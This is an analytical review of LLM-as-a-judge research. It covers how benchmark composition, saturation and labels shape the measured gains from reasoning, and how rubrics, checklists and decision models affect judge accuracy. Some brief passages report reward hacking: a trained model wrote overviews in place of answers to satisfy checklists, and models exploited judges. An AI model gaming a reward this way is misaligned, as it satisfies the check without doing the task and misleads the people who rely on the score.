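A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which items the benchmark's builders chose. The idea that their choices create the gap combines three claims, each describing a different distortion: that most items in popular benchmarks are checkable, that judges already do so well on the subjective items that they can hardly improve, and that many items labeled "chat" don't test taste at all.

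### The mix of items

The overall gain on a benchmark is a weighted average of the gains on its parts:

overall gain = (share of checkable items × gain on them) + (share of subjective items × gain on them)

Suppose reasoning adds 10 points to a judge's score on checkable items and 4 on subjective ones. If 80% of a benchmark's items are checkable, the overall gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points. If only 20% are checkable, the same judge gains 5.2 points.

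Real benchmarks differ almost as much. In the three that Zhang and colleagues used, the share of mathematics and code ranges from almost half (RewardBench) to a tenth (RewardBench 2). If all the other tasks were subjective, the same judge would gain about 7 points on RewardBench and 4.6 on RewardBench 2.

The effect also appears within JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues built 350 pairs from answers by GPT-4o and 270 from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Knowledge questions make up 44% of the first set and 57% of the second. On the first set, o3-mini's overall accuracy was 10.3 points higher with high reasoning effort than with low. If each category gained as much on the second set as it did on the first, the overall gain there would be only 8.8 points.

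The mix of categories can't create a gap between them, because it doesn't affect the gain within either one. In the invented example, the gap is 6 points whatever the proportions. However, a category can itself be a mixture. If half the items in a "chat" category contain an error that the judge can check and gain 10 points, while the other half gain 4, the category gains 7. The gap between mathematics and chat then looks like 3 points instead of 6. This kind of mixing makes the gap look smaller, whereas the explanation requires it to look larger.

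### How much room a category leaves

A judge that is already 95% accurate can gain at most 5 points. A fairer comparison uses the share of errors that reasoning removes:

share of errors removed = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (100 − accuracy without)

Raising a judge's accuracy from 95% to 96% removes 20% of its errors, while raising it from 70% to 82% removes 40%. The second gain is 12 times as large in percentage points but only twice as large in the share of errors removed.

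Whether gains are measured in points or as a share of errors corrected can even change which category seems to benefit more. Going from low to high reasoning effort, o3-mini gained more points on JudgeBench's knowledge questions (4.5) than on mathematics (3.6), but it corrected a smaller share of its errors on knowledge (7 of 57, or 12%) than on mathematics (2 of 9, or 22%). Two corrected verdicts in mathematics are too few to establish a difference between the categories.

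Verifiable items can be saturated too. Tan and colleagues report that the strongest reward model reached 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code, probably because developers often train reward models on the same data. The best reward models scored only 64% on JudgeBench. Reasoning can add at most 3 points when a judge is already 97% accurate, so saturation on verifiable items would make the gap look smaller.

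Frontier judges may now have little room to improve on either verifiable or subjective tasks, since the three that Hossain and colleagues tested already judged more than 90% of pairs from RewardBench 2 correctly.

Smaller judges are more useful for testing whether saturation hides a gain on chat. The table uses Jayarao and colleagues' RewardBench results for Qwen3 judges with thinking on and off.

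| Judge | Chat accuracy without thinking | Gain on chat (points) | Gain on mathematics and code (points) | Chat errors removed | Mathematics and code errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0% | 19.1 | 18.8 | 53% | 39% |
| 1.7B | 86.5% | 6.6 | 21.1 | 48% | 62% |
| 4B | 95.1% | 1.0 | 19.0 | 20% | 83% |

The smallest judge (1.7B) had plenty of room to improve on chat. Thinking raised its score by three times as many points on mathematics and code as on chat, but the shares of errors removed were much closer. Saturation therefore hides some of the benefit on ordinary chat.

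It doesn't fully explain the 4B results, where thinking removed 83% of errors on mathematics and code but only 20% on chat. Some of the remaining chat errors may be impossible to remove because the labels are wrong. If 3% of the chat labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score 97%, and thinking would have removed about half of the 4B judge's real errors. The share of errors removed is therefore an unreliable measure when accuracy is close to 100%.

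Saturation can't explain the safety results either. Without thinking, the 1.7B judge was wrong on 28% of the safety pairs, yet thinking removed less than 1% of those errors.

### How JudgeBench selects its pairs

JudgeBench avoids saturation because Tan and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, according to a program that checked its answers. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style is similar and a judge can't simply prefer the model that writes better. The wrong answers are also harder to spot than a much weaker model's would be. Tan and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers again, and removed those on which it disagreed with the program. The program had rejected some correct answers because of their formatting, which would have given judges an irrelevant clue.

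This procedure favours questions that are neither very easy nor very hard for the model. If each of *k* independent attempts is right with probability *s*, then

probability of keeping the question = 1 − *s*^*k* − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With five attempts, a question the model answers correctly half the time has a 94% chance of being kept. The chance falls to 23% at a success rate of 95%, and to 5% at 99%. The chance is equally low for questions the model almost never gets right.

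Extra thinking is most likely to help on questions in the middle of this range. A judge about as capable as GPT-4o can find the answer but will often miss it when giving a quick verdict. Developers look for such problems when they train models with RLVR. JudgeBench therefore selects questions on which a reasoning model has a good chance of doing better.

But the procedure can't distinguish problems the model partly understands from problems where it is guessing. A model that guesses among ten options is right 10% of the time, and five guesses will include both a right and a wrong answer 41% of the time. JudgeBench's knowledge questions have up to ten options, so some of its pairs may come from guesses about facts that GPT-4o didn't know. Longer thinking would add little on such pairs. So thinking may not help equally on the knowledge and mathematics pairs, even though both went through the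 same selection.

The difficulty of the pairs also depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. Changing the model that writes the answers can therefore change a judge's room for improvement by almost 20 points, even when the questions come from the same sources.

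A program can't check answers on matters of taste, so it can't find the questions that a model gets right only sometimes. Subjective benchmarks tend instead to use pairs that people agree on, as WritingPreferenceBench does, while the verifiable pairs are chosen for difficulty. This difference could exaggerate the gap if the pairs people agree on were also easy for judges, but general-purpose judges did little better than guessing on the writing pairs.

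### What "chat" labels record

Benchmark categories outside mathematics and code may still test correctness rather than taste. Besides mathematics, RewardBench 2 includes factuality, precise instruction following, safety and focus, which means staying on topic. A judge can check many items in these categories against facts, instructions or a policy. Small gains on them are therefore weak evidence about how reasoning affects judgments of style or creativity.

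The same problem affects older benchmarks. RewardBench combines several earlier datasets, including LLMBar, whose labels record which answer follows the user's instructions. RM-Bench focuses on subtle errors, which may be why the RM-R1 judge that did so well on English creative writing did much worse on RM-Bench's chat questions. These two results are consistent if the tests measure different skills.

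Benchmark builders can also use a proxy for human preference. They might pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's and label the strong model's answer as better without asking anyone. The label will usually be right, but the pair may be too easy to reveal much about a judge's taste. They can also let a language model choose the better answer. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier long-form benchmark, Longform RewardBench, in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* because an automated judge produced most of its labels. A judge tested on it could score well by sharing the labelling judge's biases, and would lose points if reasoning corrected those biases.

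### A test of consistency without labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces Sage, a test from December 2025 that avoids doubtful labels by using none. It measures whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench 2 and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, and the judge compares all 15 possible pairs in both orders, giving 30 verdicts.

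Sage has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Llama 3.2 1B, wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are much closer in quality.

Sage's developers also tested people on 50 of the questions, and had different people judge the two orderings of each pair of answers. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Comparing strong models with weak ones can therefore make people seem to agree much more than they do when the answers are similar in quality.

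The developers calculated two scores for the judges. The first, instability, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order of the answers. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For example, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders has zero instability, but at least two of its six verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

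Neither score directly measures accuracy. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. Across 13 models, instability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on labelled questions from RewardBench 2, so less consistent judges tend to be less accurate. But a change that makes a particular judge more consistent may not make it more accurate.

In the main test, the judges wrote an explanation before each verdict. A repeat of the test used a prompt that allowed only the verdict. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 can still think before it responds, so this prompt doesn't switch off thinking. Without explanations, average instability across the 13 judges rose from 14.7% to 16.6% on the easy version and from 41.3% to 43.6% on the hard one.

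Results for individual judges varied widely around these averages. On the hard version, removing explanations increased instability from 41.3% to 64.9% for a 30B Qwen3 model but reduced it from 46.7% to 34.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how many judges had lower instability when they wrote explanations.

| Category | Easy version: judges helped, out of 13 | Hard version: judges helped, out of 13 |
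|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12 | 4 |
| Factuality | 7 | 9 |
| Precise instruction following | 6 | 6 |
| Safety | 10 | 9 |
| Focus | 7 | 8 |
| All questions | 10 | 7 |

The contrast is largest in mathematics, where explanations made 12 of the 13 judges more consistent on the easy version but only four on the hard one. This is probably because the weak models in the easy version often got the mathematics wrong, so the judge could find the error by working through the answer. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash may have reached the same result in most of its six attempts, so the judge had to compare how well each attempt was presented.

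If that is right, a mathematics question tests verification only when the candidate answers differ in correctness. JudgeBench (Tan et al.) guarantees this for every pair, but the hard version of Sage doesn't. A question's subject can therefore be a poor guide to whether judging its answers is a verifiable task.

### Preference and correctness in long answers

LongJudgeBench, a benchmark by Chen, Dong and colleagues, has separate datasets for preference and correctness. Its outputs average about 9,250 tokens, compared with 195 in RewardBench and 446 in JudgeBench. The preference data includes 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The correctness data consists of 316 long solutions from VerifyBench, and the judge has to decide whether each final answer is right.

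One of the judges, Qwen3-32B, ran with thinking on and off. These are its accuracies on several of the datasets:

| Material | What the labels record | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Evaluators' preferences | 61.6% | 63.9% | +2.3 |
| Long solutions | Whether the final answer is correct | 49.7% | 45.9% | −3.8 |
| Long solutions, with a reference answer | Whether the final answer is correct | 78.8% | 73.4% | −5.4 |
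| Chinese research reports | Experts' scores | 56.0% | 58.3% | +2.3 |
| Medical reviews | Annotators' preferences about insight | 56.7% | 54.4% | −2.2 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | Experts' rankings | 57.3% | 39.0% | −18.3 |
| Scientific surveys, content | Experts' rankings | 61.8% | 45.5% | −16.3 |

Thinking helped slightly on creative writing and hurt slightly on correctness, the reverse of the usual gap, but both changes could be due to chance. With thinking, the judge got 12 more of 526 creative writing verdicts right, counting both orders of each pair, and 12 fewer of 316 verdicts on the correctness of long solutions. If thinking had changed 100 of those 316 verdicts, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 verdicts.

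Still, the results don't show the large gain that smaller Qwen3 judges made on RewardBench's mathematics and code. The solutions come from the hard part of VerifyBench, which was selected from cases where strong models disagreed. Selecting hard cases can leave a judge more room to improve, but it can also produce items that the judge still gets wrong after thinking.

The drop on scientific surveys is too large to dismiss as chance. The judge had to rank four surveys, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Chen, Dong and colleagues count it as an error when the judge fails to return a valid verdict, including when the text exceeds the model's limit. Part of the drop may therefore come from failed runs rather than worse judgment.

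The creative-writing results also show why measuring a judge's consistency can't replace measuring its accuracy. Thinking made Qwen3-32B more accurate on these pairs, but it also contradicted itself more often when the order changed, on 21.3% of pairs instead of 16.0%. On a consistency test like Sage, this judge would have seemed to get worse.

### Which claims could hide a real gain

If researchers report each category separately, the mix of items can't hide a gain on subjective tasks. But the gain may still not show up if judges already score near the maximum, as they seem to on RewardBench's ordinary chat items. And if a benchmark's labels leave out questions of taste, it can't show whether reasoning helps on them.

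But saturation and proxy labels can't explain the small gains on creative writing and Chatbot Arena votes. On creative writing, thinking removed only about 6% of Qwen3-32B's errors, even though the model was far from 100% accurate and the labels came from people who had scored creativity, style and emotional effect. J1's 70B judge hardly improved on Chatbot Arena votes, even though those are real preferences and it agreed with only about two-thirds of them. The choice of items therefore explains part of the gap between mathematics and "chat", but not the weak results on benchmarks that do measure taste.

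A fairer comparison would match verifiable and subjective pairs by difficulty before testing whether reasoning helps. Researchers would have to measure difficulty with a judge other than the one being tested. For example, suppose a judge guesses on 100 pairs and gets 50 wrong. If researchers keep only those 50 and run the same judge again, it will get about 25 right by guessing. Its accuracy will seem to have risen from 0% to 50%, although the judge has not improved.

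## Rubrics and checklists as checkable substitutes for overall judgement

A rubric replaces an overall question, such as "Which poem is better?", with narrower ones, such as whether the lines rhyme. This makes more of the judging checkable while the poems stay the same, so researchers can use rubrics to help test whether checkability is what makes reasoning useful.

A rubric for the two snow poems might have four criteria, each with a weight. A negative weight marks a fault.

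| Criterion | Weight | Rhymed poem | Unrhymed poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes clear that this is the winter's first snow | 3 | No | Yes |
| Rhymes | 3 | Yes | No |
| Contains a concrete image | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a worn phrase | −2 | Yes ("without a sound") | No |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for adding up the marks:

score = (weights of merits present + weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

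The rhymed poem earns 3 + 2 = 5 points out of 10, and the unrhymed poem earns 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. If the rubric's writer doubled the weight of rhyme, the rhymed poem would win 8 to 7, out of 13 points. So people who disagree about which poem is better can disagree about the criteria and weights instead.

Some criteria still depend on taste. A program could check the rhymes, but a reader who doesn't find "without a sound" worn would give both poems 7 points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check criteria with a definite target and a language model to judge the "fuzzy" ones.

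### Whether criteria help reasoning or replace it

A rubric could increase or reduce the gain from reasoning. Reasoning might start to help once the judge has criteria to check. Or the criteria might make reasoning unnecessary, because the judge had been using reasoning to work out what to look for. The RM-R1 judges, for example, write their own criteria for chat requests before they compare the responses.

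Suppose reasoning raises a judge's accuracy on preference pairs from 60% to 64% when it has no rubric. If reasoning raises accuracy from 63% to 73% when the judge has a rubric, the rubric has made reasoning more useful. If accuracy with the rubric is 66% whether or not the judge reasons, the rubric has replaced reasoning. Researchers need all four measurements to tell these cases apart, because a judge that gains nothing from reasoning when it has a rubric might also gain nothing when it doesn't have one.

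The training explanation predicts that reasoning helps a judge more when it has a rubric, but the re-solving explanation predicts this only for criteria with an answer to work out. If criteria replace reasoning, that would count against a strict version of re-solving, in which reasoning is no use on subjective tasks.

### From marks on criteria to agreement with people

Suppose two answers truly meet 7 and 5 of 10 equally weighted criteria, and the judge misjudges each criterion independently with probability *e*. The measured difference between the totals is 2(1 − 2*e*) on average. Its standard deviation is √(20*e*(1 − *e*)), because the judge gives 20 marks in all. With a normal approximation, the probability of ranking the answers correctly is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

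*z* = 2(1 − 2*e*) ÷ √(20*e*(1 − *e*))

Lowering the error rate from 0.15 to 0.05 raises *z* from about 0.88 to about 1.85 and the chance of a correct ranking from 81.0% to 96.8%.

But people may prefer the answer that meets fewer criteria. Suppose the true totals match people's overall preference in only 75% of pairs, and these mismatches are unrelated to the judge's errors. If *r* is the probability of a correct ranking, the judge agrees with people at this rate:

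agreement = 0.75*r* + 0.25(1 − *r*)

Agreement with people is 65.5% with the higher error rate and 73.4% with the lower one. More careful marking improves the ranking by 15.8 points but agreement by only 7.9, and even perfect marking would give 75% agreement. The measured benefit of reasoning therefore depends on whether researchers compare the judge with correct marks on the criteria or with people's overall preferences.

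Real error rates vary. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 criteria applied to reasoning problems. If the annotators were always right, the model's error rate would be about 11%, and at that rate it would rank the two answers in the example correctly about 87% of the time.

### Rubrics for medical answers

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses rubrics to mark open-ended medical advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as pairing 5,000 conversations with about 48,000 clinician-written criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and using GPT-4 judges to apply them.

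Such criteria can be hard to apply. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer judges on a sample of HealthBench replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the majority of human raters on 79.6% of verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4%. If every mismatch were the judge's error, Gemini would rank the two answers in the example correctly about 74% of the time, and Luna about 66%.

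Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as rewards to train a 7B Qwen2.5 model. In the comparison below, the judge gave each answer a single overall score, with or without a rubric. The table shows how the trained models did on 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
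| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a reference answer. Rubrics written with a reference helped more, perhaps because they can contain the answer. One example question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric gives both the calculation, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, and the smaller initial dose that the answer should recommend. A judge with this rubric doesn't have to solve the problem, which could explain part of the rubric's benefit.

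The best rubric method improved on direct scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but only 7% on multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges on pairs of answers, each with one answer approved by a practitioner and a deliberately altered version. Rubrics improved accuracy at every model size, and smaller judges gained the most. This may be because smaller judges are worse at working out what matters, although the alterations may also have broken the things the rubrics listed. The test didn't compare judges with and without long reasoning.

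### Checklists written for each request

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied the same idea to ordinary requests. They had models of different sizes answer each of 130,000 requests to find out what could go wrong. A larger model then made a checklist for each request by turning the possible failures into yes-or-no questions, and weighted each question from 0 to 100.

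For each checklist question, a 72B Qwen2.5 judge scored the answer 25 times from 0 to 100, and the scores were averaged. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, its result was averaged with the judge's. The weighted total across questions determined which of two answers a 7B model should learn to prefer.

The most informative comparison is with the same judge giving an overall score, because little changes besides the checklist. The table also includes Skywork, a reward model. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model meets the requirements in a request, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test chat.

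| Source of the training preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench (all requirements met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge's overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

Training with the judge improved the model on all four tests when the judge used a checklist, but made the model worse on all four without one. For one translation request, the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and an incoherent string of text in several languages. When it scored the checklist questions instead, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the incoherent text 0.

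Checklists worked less well as a substitute for general preferences. Skywork did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, and was more accurate at choosing the better answer in RewardBench, by 9 points on Chat Hard and nearly 22 on safety. Checklists seem to help most when a request consists largely of requirements.

### Reasoning when the judge already has criteria

Several 2026 studies address more directly whether a judge still needs to reason once it has criteria, but their results conflict. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark on following instructions, reports that judges are more reliable when they reason and when they mark one criterion at a time. This is probably because reasoning makes them look for evidence in the answer instead of relying on a first impression.

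*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Across 3,456 verdicts made with a rubric, raising the judge's reasoning effort didn't change the average scores, and neither did replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with Claude Opus 5. More effort did make the scores more consistent. When Luna marked the same answer repeatedly, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. Averaging four or five low-effort scores would reduce the variation by about as much, if they vary independently. But stable average scores don't show that the marks are correct, and a judge set to low effort may still do some reasoning.

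The type of mark may explain some of the conflict. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges notice facts missing from AI-written clinical notes. Giving the judge a list of facts to look for improved its verdicts, and a rerun without reasoning on 38 pairs of notes showed that the improvement didn't come from extra effort. Reasoning seemed to matter when the judge had to choose between "full", "partial" and "absent". In a small pilot without reasoning, it never chose "partial" in 150 marks, but it did in a further test with reasoning. So reasoning may add little when the judge has to check whether something is there, and more when it has to decide how much is enough.

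Rao and Callison-Burch found that neither high reasoning effort nor more expensive models changed their main conclusions across 5,003 verdicts on individual criteria. The judges largely shared their remaining errors on graded criteria. On HelpSteer2, the judges' average weighted kappa was 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with people. Applying the same criteria more carefully may not close this gap if the judges share an interpretation that people don't hold.

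Rubrics don't always replace reasoning. They helped Jayarao and colleagues' judges less than thinking did on mathematics and code, and they didn't stop models from exploiting the judges that Liu and colleagues had trained without reasoning.

### Fast judges with a checklist

Decision models, a newer kind of judge, make it possible to study criteria without written reasoning. A decision model reads a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns only a probability for each answer. TypeSafe's Jev is the best-known example. On the HealthBench criteria, it matched the human majority on 77.1% of verdicts, within the range of Rao and Callison-Burch's three language-model judges.

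In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 decision models in two ways. In the choice test, the model saw two answers together and picked the better one, or saw four and picked the best on RewardBench 2. In the checklist test, it saw each answer separately and responded to six general questions, such as whether the answer followed every instruction, and three to six specific ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the specific questions and was told not to solve the problem.

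Checklists helped mainly the weaker models. They raised the accuracy of four models by 8.1 to 17.2 points on LLMBar, and of four models by 11.0 to 13.7 points on RewardBench 2. Among the five strongest models, the only significant gain was pplx-decider's 6.9 points on RM-Bench. Subramanian suggests that checklists make up for a weak model's difficulty in comparing answers and don't add information that a strong model lacks.

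The most useful comparison is between two small models with the same base. Kev-4B is a decision model, and Qwen3.5-4B is an ordinary language model that can judge with or without thinking.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B, no thinking | Kev-4B, choice | Kev-4B, checklist | Qwen3.5-4B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 68.3% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 67.3% | 71.8% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
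| RewardBench 2 (mixed) | 72.3% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| MT-Bench (people's votes) | 81.5% | 80.2% | 78.3% | Not tested |

On instruction following, the checklist brought the fast judge within 3.6 points of the thinking judge, a difference that could be due to chance. On JudgeBench, the thinking judge was still 15.7 points ahead. This may be because judging instruction following mostly requires knowing what to look for, whereas a criterion such as "the final answer is correct" still leaves the judge to do the calculation.

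The checklist also changed the format, since the judge saw each answer separately and the method averaged several responses. On LLMBar, the general questions alone scored 80.9%, so questions written for the particular request were hardly necessary. Those specific questions mattered much more on RewardBench 2, where they scored 70.3% on their own, compared with 60.3% for the general ones.

A reference answer helped more than a checklist on JudgeBench. With answers written by GPT-5.6, Kev-4B reached 88.0%, and 11 of the 14 decision models reached 90.3–93.4%, close to GPT-5.6 with reasoning (93.1%). This supports re-solving more strongly than Jayarao and colleagues' results, in which references gave less than half the benefit of thinking. Subramanian's references came from a much stronger model, and the judge only had to check whether the final answers agreed. Kev-4B was still well behind the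 best thinking judge on code, where matching answers is difficult.

Neither checklists nor reasoning helped judges much in matching people's preferences. On MT-Bench votes, the checklist lowered Kev-4B's accuracy by 1.9 points and raised Jev's by 0.3, and both changes could be due to chance. On 300 answers from HelpSteer2, GPT-5.6's overall scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.431 without reasoning and 0.432 with it. The highest correlation for a decision model was 0.498, though the margins of error overlap. If that lead is real, the agreement ceiling can't explain why reasoning didn't help GPT-5.6.

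Subramanian didn't run the thinking judge with a checklist, so we can't tell from these results whether one would have made its reasoning more useful. The thinking results are also less exact than the others, because the judge saw the answers in only one order and was often cut off at 4,000 tokens.

### What reliability statistics describe

To check whether a judge applies a rubric's criteria correctly, researchers sometimes borrow statistics from educational testing that can be computed without knowing the correct marks. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that these statistics can reflect properties of the answers and the checklist rather than the judge's performance.

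Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, and controlled which items each answer contained, so the correct marks were known exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers, and 180 of its responses were usable. It made errors on 4.72% of the items, and nearly all of them were accepting an item that was missing. It accepted 10.4% of the missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present.

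KR-20, a common statistic, measures whether the items in a test tend to rank answers in the same way. With *K* items and an average correlation of *ρ* between them, its standardised form is

reliability = *Kρ* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *K* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.098, which gives 0.52. The formula contains no term for the judge's errors. Those errors can change *ρ*, but so can the choice of answers. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate produced KR-20 values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how widely the answers differed in quality.

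The table compares the statistics on the judge's marks with those on perfect marks. The ranges cover pass marks from 4 to 7 items.

| Statistic | Judge's marks | Perfect marks | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 | Whether the items rank answers consistently |
| Dependability index | 0.52–0.74 | 0.54–0.68 | How far scores lie from the pass mark, relative to error |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.75–0.88 | 0.75–0.85 | Whether a pass or fail would survive a different sample of items |
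| Agreement with correct pass or fail | 0.90–0.96 | 1.00 | How accurate the judge's decisions are |

Only agreement with the correct decisions distinguishes the judge from a perfect marker. If reasoning raised KR-20, it might have made the judge's errors more consistent rather than its marks more accurate. Zhu recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections for each checklist item, which can also reveal badly written items. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

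Zhu's judge also made errors that clustered within questions and answers, unlike the independent errors in the ranking example. If a judge is lenient towards one answer as a whole, several errors can favour that answer at once and reverse the ranking more easily than the formula predicts.

### The objection that rubrics measure what is easy to list

The main objection to rubrics is that some qualities are much easier to turn into criteria than others. It is easy to write a yes-or-no question about whether a poem rhymes, but hard to write one that captures why a line is moving. A judge may therefore get better at applying the rubric without getting better at recognising good writing.

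Early in training, Viswanathan and colleagues' model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, apparently because the overview satisfied the checklist. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), giving judges only the same rubric structure restored 62% of their total agreement. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that a rubric captures quality.

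A checklist can also require too much, so that judges reject correct work. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges using hand-written checks passed 95.8–100% of correct reports, but judges using generated checks passed only 0–4.2%. Presenting the hand-written checks as a paragraph or as separate scores hardly changed the results. But without the criteria, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, and Claude Opus passed 75% of them.

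One reply is to write better criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues tried building checklists by looking for failures in sample answers. Their own ratings of how comprehensive the checklists were rose from 74 to 82 out of 100, but GPT-4o's ratings fell from 69.2 to 64.8. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when they based rubrics on reference answers. They also got better results with the full set of criteria than with the essential ones alone (37.2% against 34.9% on HealthBench). Removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance gave 38.8%, so the choice of criteria may sometimes matter more than their weights.

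Another reply is to keep some overall judgment. To stop their model from writing overviews, Viswanathan and colleagues required in every checklist that the answer address the request directly and suit its context, and they gave this requirement the maximum weight of 100. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score than when they added up separate marks. Both methods can credit qualities that a list leaves out, but they make the judging less checkable because the judge must again decide how much those qualities count.

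## Partly verifiable tasks as tests between the explanations

An arithmetic problem has a right answer that a judge can reach by reasoning and that people agree on, while a choice between two competent poems has none of these properties. All four explanations therefore fit the finding that reasoning helps judges more on mathematics than on poetry. Tasks with only some of these properties are better tests, because the explanations predict different results for them.

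The table sorts some real judgments by the three properties. The entries are approximate.

| Judgment | Does a right answer exist? | Can reasoning reach it? | Do people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a calculation is right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a stated fact is true | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Whether a reply breaks a written policy | In clear cases | Usually, by applying the rules | Mostly |
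| Whether every sentence starts with A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a travel post is engaging | No | No | Partly |
| Whether a program is correct | Yes | Yes, by tracing it | Yes |
| Whether a program is readable | No | No | Partly |
| Whether a proof is valid | Yes | Yes, but there is no final answer to match | Partly |
| Whether an agent has completed a subgoal | Yes | Yes | Almost always |
| Whether that subgoal was feasible | Yes | Not always | Usually |

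Here is what three of the explanations predict for the reasoning gain. The fourth, choice of items, predicts for every kind of task that reasoning should help wherever judges still make many mistakes.

| Case | Re-solving | Training | Agreement ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | A gain only if thinking helps the judge recall the answer | Little gain, with nothing to calculate or test | A visible gain |
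| Safety under a written policy | A gain where the policy allows one verdict | A gain, since applying rules resembles checking | A visible gain if annotators share the policy |
| Countable constraints and prose | Little gain on either | A gain on the constraints only | A gain on both, smaller on prose |
| Correct and readable code | A small gain on correctness, since programs are hard to match | A large gain on correctness only | A gain on both, smaller on readability |
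| Proofs | Little gain | A gain | A gain, smaller where graders disagree |
| An agent's steps | Little gain, since the judge can't carry out the task itself | A gain on whatever the record lets the judge check | A gain on every aspect |

### Facts that a judge may not recall

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning gave judges smaller gains on knowledge questions than on mathematics, and sometimes made them worse. If a known right answer were enough to make reasoning useful, judges should have gained as much on both. Many of the knowledge questions also require more than recall. They cover 14 college subjects, including physics and chemistry, where a judge can sometimes calculate the answer, which should have made the gain larger.

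The obvious reply is that thinking can't produce a fact the judge doesn't remember, but recent experiments show that this is too simple. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models short factual questions with reasoning on and off. Most of the questions needed only a single fact, yet reasoning helped every model. Part of the benefit came from computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was still higher than without reasoning, at 26.2% instead of 20.6% on one dataset and 55.4% instead of 45.7% on the other. (The row of dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 had no such effect on word problems.)

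Most of the remaining benefit came from recalling related facts, which made the right answer easier to find. But answers were more often false when the reasoning contained invented facts.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the start of the original Wikipedia passage. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't retrieve directly, but only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored.

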